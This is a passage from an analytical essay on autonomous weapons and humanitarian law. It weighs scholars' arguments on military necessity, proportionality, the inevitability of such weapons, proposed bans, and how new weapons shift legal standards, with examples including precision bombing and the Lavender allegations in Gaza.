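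Lawyers usually limit a commander's discretion by asking what a reasonable commander would have decided, and an ICRC expert meeting report devotes a part to this assessment. The test should identify an officer whose valuation is far from the norm, but it helps much less if the whole profession's sense of a reasonable valuation has shifted, because the investigator has to take the standard from that profession. Schmitt accepts the general possibility of such a shift, writing that the interpretation and application of existing law "may also echo the new circumstances".

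So the objection holds for flat prohibitions but not for rules that depend on judgment. Proportionality is one such rule, and there are others. The Hague Regulations forbid destroying enemy property unless the necessities of war "imperatively" demand it, and the 1954 convention on cultural property allows a similar exception. A change in what officers see as necessary would affect these rules directly, without first changing judgments of proportionality.

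Experts also disagree about whether necessity limits force in its own right. Schmitt once thought it did but had changed his mind by 2010. The ICRC holds that an operation must be necessary even when no specific rule prohibits it. If the ICRC is right, a broad idea of necessity would weaken a safeguard beyond the specific rules. Schmitt's later view is that this safeguard does not exist, in which case a broad idea of necessity could weaken only the rules themselves.

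New capabilities could also make the law more demanding, because they expand what commanders can do to protect civilians. Attackers must take feasible precautions, and many states understand "feasible" to mean practicable or practically possible in the circumstances. If a robot can wait, or move closer to check a house, its commander may have to make it do so. Szilagyi and Kerr's conclusion holds only if new capabilities affect perceived necessity more than they affect precautions, and the idea of a normative pull does not by itself show that they would.

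### Using necessity to forbid killing

In *The Problem with Killer Robots* (*Journal of Military Ethics*, 2020), published five years before his defence of autonomous weapons on distinction, Wood argues that better robots make killing less necessary. Like Szilagyi and Kerr, he starts by granting the other side its best case. He assumes that robots have the advantages Arkin claims for them and aim better than any soldier, then asks why such a machine would need to kill anyone.

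An army wins by putting enemy soldiers out of action, and wounding them is usually enough. A robot with excellent aim could do this by shooting at their arms or legs. Wood relies on Article 35 of Additional Protocol I, which prohibits weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", and on the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned certain exploding bullets on the ground that disabling men is enough for victory. If disabling works as well as killing, a robot designed to kill would probably be unlawful.

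When killing is necessary, Wood would have the robot ask a human for permission. The human could approve lethal force in advance for a whole engagement, which avoids split-second decisions but makes the check much weaker. Under Article 36, a state that wants its robots to kill on their own would first have to demonstrate the military advantage.

The argument depends on that advantage being small or absent. Wood concedes that necessity would be no objection to lethal robots if they fought significantly better and the extra harm was proportionate. Many lawyers would object to the argument at an earlier step, since they read the law as allowing attacks on enemy combatants because of their status, whether or not each death is needed. Wood answers that the violence must still serve a military purpose, and that allowing any harm that brings some advantage would revive *Kriegsräson*.

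Wood treats necessity as a fact about what victory requires, so better aim reduces it. Szilagyi and Kerr focus on what armies believe they need, which the same improvement can increase even as the real need shrinks. Both could be right. A robot able to disable every defender of a trench might make killing them legally unnecessary, and also lead its commander to believe that every trench now has to be cleared.

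### Objecting to perfect obedience

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, come closer to Szilagyi and Kerr. They too assume that autonomous weapons obey humanitarian law at least as well as people do, and they object that the law permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but does not require them to.

Shany and Shereshevsky borrow an example from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who took it from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. Orwell saw a half-dressed enemy soldier running along a trench, holding up his trousers, and did not shoot, partly because of the trousers. Shooting would have been lawful, and the soldier survived because Orwell was free to do less than the law allowed. Shany and Shereshevsky regard this freedom as part of human dignity, for both the shooter and the target. They therefore want a human to be able to intervene while an autonomous weapon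 is engaging its target. Without one, they fear, armies could use all the force the law permits against every lawful target, all the time.

Szilagyi and Kerr acknowledge that a dramatic reduction in suffering might outweigh their objection, and that the objection would be somewhat weaker if engineers built machines that held back as people sometimes do. They also acknowledge that it is difficult to say existing law already prohibits the weapons.

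Shany and Shereshevsky's concern about unused permissions corresponds to the second row of the table. The limit on each attack stays at three deaths, but the army carries out attacks that soldiers might once have chosen not to make. Szilagyi and Kerr's distinctive claim concerns the third row, in which the limit itself rises. An army could at least partly address Shany and Shereshevsky's concern by programming its robots to stay well below the legal limit. That would do less to address Szilagyi and Kerr's, because the officers who chose the lower figure could raise it again as they came to rely on the robots.

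## Where the sides disagree on inevitability, a ban and shifting standards

Officers can come to rely on armed robots only if armies field them. Anderson and Waxman think armies are bound to do so, while Szilagyi and Kerr think governments still have a choice.

### Whether the weapons are inevitable

Anderson and Waxman wrote in 2012 that lethal autonomous machines "will inevitably enter the future battlefield". They argued that better sensors and computers would make the machines possible, and that the quickening pace of combat and political pressure to protect soldiers and civilians would make armies want them. A year later they still called the march of automation "frankly inevitable", but they expected genuine autonomy to remain rare for the foreseeable future and to appear mainly where human reactions are too slow. They also denied that inevitability put the weapons beyond regulation.

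Kerr and Szilagyi object that people presume both that armies will deploy these weapons and that the weapons will outperform human soldiers. They argue that adoption is avoidable. This conflicts less than it seems to with Anderson and Waxman's position, because Anderson and Waxman expect the early machines to shoot down missiles or hunt submarines, while Szilagyi and Kerr warn about full autonomy in complicated situations. An army could buy automatic missile defences without ever sending a robot to clear a street.

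Anderson and Waxman describe how competition might push that army into the street anyway. They expected someone, perhaps in China or Russia, to build and sell a weapon that fires at whatever is shooting, regardless of nearby civilians. Such a weapon is much easier to make than a lawful one. An army that faced it might need faster, more autonomous defences. This comes close to Szilagyi and Kerr's claim that a new weapon changes what armies regard as necessary, except that here the army would really need the new defences.

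Jody Williams, a Nobel peace laureate and a founder of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, made a point similar to Szilagyi and Kerr's thesis in VICE's *The Inevitabilities of Killer Robots*. In her view, the only inevitable result of fielding the weapons would be "the creation of military necessity where none yet exists", since no army could need them when none had them. By necessity she means the need to own a weapon, which drives an arms race, rather than the legal test for a particular attack. The similarity is not evidence that either borrowed from the other.

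Military planners have long wanted more autonomy. Human Rights Watch quoted a US plan for ground robots in which full autonomy was the "ultimate goal", and a British estimate from 2011 that fully autonomous swarms could be available in 2025. The British ministry behind that estimate also said it had no intention of developing weapons that operated without human intervention. In November 2026, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported activists' view that armed drones able to strike independently had appeared in some conflict zones but were not yet widespread. Activists have good reason to stress the danger, so their admission that use is still limited carries some weight. On Wood's broader definition, autonomous weapons have existed for decades, so their arrival is no longer a matter of prediction.

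The clearest sign of American intentions is the Autonomous Warfare Command, a new military headquarters that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced on 30 September 2026. Hegseth presented it as a response to advances in drone warfare and AI-enabled targeting (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Under a memo of 30 November, the Pentagon must choose a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command in initial operation by 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Each armed service will set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

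The command's name suggests more autonomy than its mission, which the memo defines as building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". A drone with a human pilot on the ground is unmanned but not autonomous. The command still matters to this dispute because the services are creating career fields in robotics, and officers whose careers depend on robots will be hard to persuade to give them up. Kerr warned of roughly this kind of dependence. But the command needs legislation from Congress, although according to the memo the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. The people making these decisions could decide differently.

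Deployment would not by itself prove Anderson and Waxman right, because even if every army deployed autonomous weapons, each could have chosen not to. Better evidence would come from states that had a working autonomous weapon and were losing soldiers because they didn't use it. If state after state in that position deployed it, "inevitable" would be a fair description. There is a precedent against inevitability, since states banned blinding lasers before the lasers were fully operational, as Bode and Huelss (2022) note in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*. But blinding lasers have a narrow use, so armies gave up little by renouncing them, whereas autonomy could be useful in almost any weapon.

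### Whether to ban them

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity* in 2012. They asked states to ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons through a binding treaty and national laws, and to start reviewing component technologies at once. They also wanted roboticists to adopt a code of conduct.

Their main argument was that the machines could not obey humanitarian law. To tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter, a soldier has to understand the intentions behind a person's actions, and they thought a robot could never do this. They made a similar argument about proportionality and necessity. These arguments depend on what machines can do, so they weaken as machines improve. Wood's reply that many targets are radars or tanks already limits where they apply.

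The other objections to autonomous weapons would still apply if the technology improved. A robot has no compassion, so a dictator could use it against a crowd without fearing that it would change sides. Leaders who risk none of their own soldiers may go to war more readily, which would shift the burden of war onto civilians. After an unlawful killing, the commander, the programmer and the manufacturer might each have a good defence, and nobody can punish the robot. Schmitt answers this last objection by holding the person who launches the weapon responsible. That works well if the launch was reckless, but not if a carefully tested machine does something nobody foresaw.

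Anderson and Waxman object that nobody can clearly define what a ban would cover, that some states will defect, and that a ban would sacrifice humanitarian gains.

If autonomy develops gradually, as Szilagyi and Kerr describe, a ban is hard to define because a treaty has to pick one small upgrade to forbid. That upgrade can be as small as a change of mode, which is reportedly all South Korea's sentry robot needed. Bode and Huelss report that years of talks in Geneva had not produced an agreed definition. Supporters of a ban have responded by asking for "meaningful human control" over each use of force, whatever the hardware. That avoids having to classify every weapon, but "meaningful" still has to be defined, and an inspector would have to examine operators' training, workload and time to intervene as well as the software.

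On defection, Anderson and Waxman think it a "dangerous mistake" to believe that American restraint could have stopped such capabilities from emerging. They argue that a ban would be worse than none if it bound scrupulous states but didn't stop others from selling indiscriminate street robots. Their third objection is that even an effective ban could harm civilians, because it would give up forms of automation that might make force more precise, and the people a better weapon would have spared are hard to see.

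Szilagyi and Kerr do not answer these objections in their joint papers, because their argument there does not rest on a demand for a ban, which would be one of several possible responses. In their joint article, they doubt that humanitarian law is the best or only way to regulate the weapons, and they invite alternatives. They summarize their joint chapter as asking readers to consider what happens when the people with power to deploy such robots have not come to terms with the implications.

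Kerr went much further under his own name in 2014, when he asked Canada for a national moratorium on using killer robots as part of the launch of the Canadian campaign. He also asked for openness about weapons reviews and an exchange of best practices with other states, two requests that Anderson and Waxman could have endorsed. He gave moral reasons as well as the legal one, writing that letting robots decide who lives or dies "crosses a fundamental moral line".

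A year later, Kerr signed an open letter by AI researchers calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. In *A Ban On Killer Robots Is The Ethical Choice* (Kerr 2015), he addressed the objection that a ban would not stop everyone. He agreed, but said this was beside the point because delegating the decision to kill is wrong no matter who does it. He cited Charles Gonthier, a Canadian Supreme Court judge, who had written that difficulty in enforcing a ban is no reason to give up on it.

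This answers the argument from defection well, since states keep laws against murder although murders continue. It answers the argument from lost gains less well, because that argument is also a moral one. If an autonomous weapon would kill three civilians where a human crew would kill ten, anyone defending the moral line has to explain why it matters more than the other seven lives. Kerr thought efficacy alone could never justify the gamble. He had been less absolute when writing with Szilagyi, as they allowed that a dramatic reduction in suffering might outweigh their objection.

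In his last major intervention, on 2 November 2017, Kerr and four leading AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Rich Sutton and Doina Precup, wrote to the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau. Their letter, *Call for an International Ban on the Weaponization of Artificial Intelligence* (Kerr, Bengio and colleagues, 2017), asked him to make Canada the twentieth country to support a ban on weapons that remove meaningful human control. The University of Ottawa's *An Open Letter to the Prime Minister of Canada* reported more than 200 supporters from the country's research community, and the total later passed 650. Mines Action Canada, a campaign group, used the letter to answer states that feared a ban would hold back AI research in general.

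Szilagyi was not one of the letter's five authors, and it is unconfirmed whether she signed it. She is not known to have called for a ban, so it can't be assumed that she and Kerr both support one.

The letter's model was the Ottawa Treaty, the landmine ban that Canada initiated in 1996. The treaty's record offers evidence for both sides. Most of the world joined it, and it made landmines disreputable. But China, Russia and the United States stayed out, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states complied only until they came to see landmines as necessary. Those five withdrew in 2025 and 2026, citing the threat from Russia.

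Support for a ban has grown since the letter. Bode and Huelss count 30 states in favour by January 2021, although China supported a ban only on use. Diplomacy has moved more slowly. The Convention on Conventional Weapons works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Before its conference in November 2026, Brazil and six other countries proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. ABC News reports that on 21 November the conference agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. The Science Diplomat, in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), also reports that the rules' legal force remains open. The United States had wanted a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

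This partly supports Anderson and Waxman's doubts about a ban, since the states best placed to build the weapons are the ones holding out. But willing states could still agree a treaty outside the consensus procedure. Its supporters would need to show that inspectors could apply its definition to a machine like the South Korean sentry, and that members under military pressure would comply with the treaty. Testing the argument that a ban would give up gains in protecting civilians would require armies to publish comparable figures for civilian harm from autonomous and human-controlled attacks on similar targets in similar places. Little of that information is public, and it could not settle whether Kerr's moral line exists.

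### Whether new weapons shift the standard

The international relations scholars Bode and Huelss give the most developed account of how weapons could loosen standards, as Szilagyi and Kerr fear. They define norms as standards of appropriateness, distinct from law. States make law deliberately, by treaty, or through custom, which requires a general practice that states accept as law. Norms can also grow out of what armed forces repeatedly do, without negotiation and before the practice is general enough to count as custom.

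Bode and Huelss use armed drones as their example. No treaty prohibits drones, so whether a strike is lawful depends on the ordinary rules. Yet they write that access to drones appears to have made targeted killing seem acceptable to some states that would not have accepted it before. In justifying their strikes, those states interpreted legal standards such as imminence in competing ways, and Bode and Huelss find less agreement on what these standards mean than there was ten years earlier.

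The example fits the mechanism Szilagyi and Kerr describe but does not quite support their conclusion. Imminence is mainly a concept in the law on when a state may resort to force, whereas proportionality, as they use the term, governs attacks within a war. The cause is also hard to isolate, because the United States adopted a broader view of self-defence after the attacks of September 2001, just as armed drones became available. Without drones, it might have pursued the same people with missiles and commandos.

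Anderson and Waxman also accept that practice shapes norms. Their plan for adapting the law depends on it, and they urge the United States to share its practices before expectations settle on either a ban or no restraint at all. They are more confident than Szilagyi and Kerr that careful states can steer the process. In the past, practice has strengthened some restraints and weakened others. The use of chemical weapons in the First World War led to their stigma and regulation. But a 1936 protocol required submarine crews to put a merchant ship's passengers and crew in a place of safety before sinking it, and both sides disregarded it in the Second World War. The Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had violated the protocol, but did not base his sentence on those violations, partly because the British and Americans had fought in much the same way.

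Precision bombing is the best counterexample to Szilagyi and Kerr's argument. A 1941 British study of night raids on Germany found that only about one in three of the crews who reported attacking their target had come within five miles of it. By the 2003 invasion of Iraq, about two-thirds of the bombs and missiles that coalition aircraft used were guided. As Schmitt argues, expectations rose when bombing became more accurate.

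Technology and a deliberate change in the law both contributed to this shift. In 1977 states adopted Additional Protocol I, which bans treating a whole city as one target when it contains several separate military objectives. The accuracy of modern bombs made this ban easier to comply with.

Precision also let air forces attack targets they could not have hit earlier without destroying the surrounding district. In April 1999 NATO bombed the headquarters of Serbian state television in the middle of Belgrade. A committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal estimated that between ten and seventeen people died, and concluded that this toll was high but not clearly disproportionate if the station was a lawful target. Guided bombs had reduced the expected harm enough to make such an attack legally arguable. As in the earlier numerical example, more attacks became permissible, but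 this does not show that officers accepted more deaths for the same advantage.

Allegations about Israel's war in Gaza come closer to showing that. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine published accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers of Lavender, a system that used AI to mark people as suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The officers said it had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war, and that a person might spend about twenty seconds on a name before approving a strike. They also said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill a junior militant, where it had earlier allowed none, and more than a hundred to kill some senior commanders.

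The Israeli military rejected this account. It said it used no AI system to identify militants or predict who was one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said that analysts had to examine each target independently and that it did not carry out strikes expected to cause excessive civilian harm.

Even on the officers' account, Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, because it recommended people as targets and humans approved and carried out the attacks. A twenty-second check would raise the same worry about automation bias as C-RAM's half-second override, but with Lavender a person still had to act before anyone fired. If the case supports Szilagyi and Kerr at all, it supports a broader thesis about military software.

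A rise from zero to 15 or more for the same rank of target is the kind of change their argument predicts, but the accounts do not show that Lavender caused it. The change came after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, when Israel's war aims and public mood had also changed, and commanders, not the software, set the limits. One officer told the *Guardian* that the permitted number went up and down during the war and was at one point as low as five. Because Lavender stayed in use, it can't by itself explain why the limit moved in both directions. Its long list of names plausibly made it possible to carry out a permissive policy, in which case Lavender would have enabled the change more than started it.

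The officers also said that the army preferred to use unguided bombs against junior militants, to save the expensive ones. If so, having precise weapons had not created a firm expectation that the army would use them, and the tightening that Schmitt describes is less secure than it looks.

To separate the effect of a weapon from the effect of a war, researchers would need to compare an army's limits on civilian harm for the same kind of target before and after it adopted the weapon, while its aims and the threat it faced stayed roughly the same. A similar army without the weapon would be a useful comparison. Many forces record these limits when they estimate collateral damage, but they rarely release them. Stable limits across several armies would be strong evidence against Szilagyi and Kerr's argument. Rising limits would support it, but an army that accepts more deaths may simply be breaking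 the law. To show that the law itself had loosened, researchers would also have to find military lawyers, manuals or courts accepting an attack as proportionate when they would once have called it excessive for the same expected gain.
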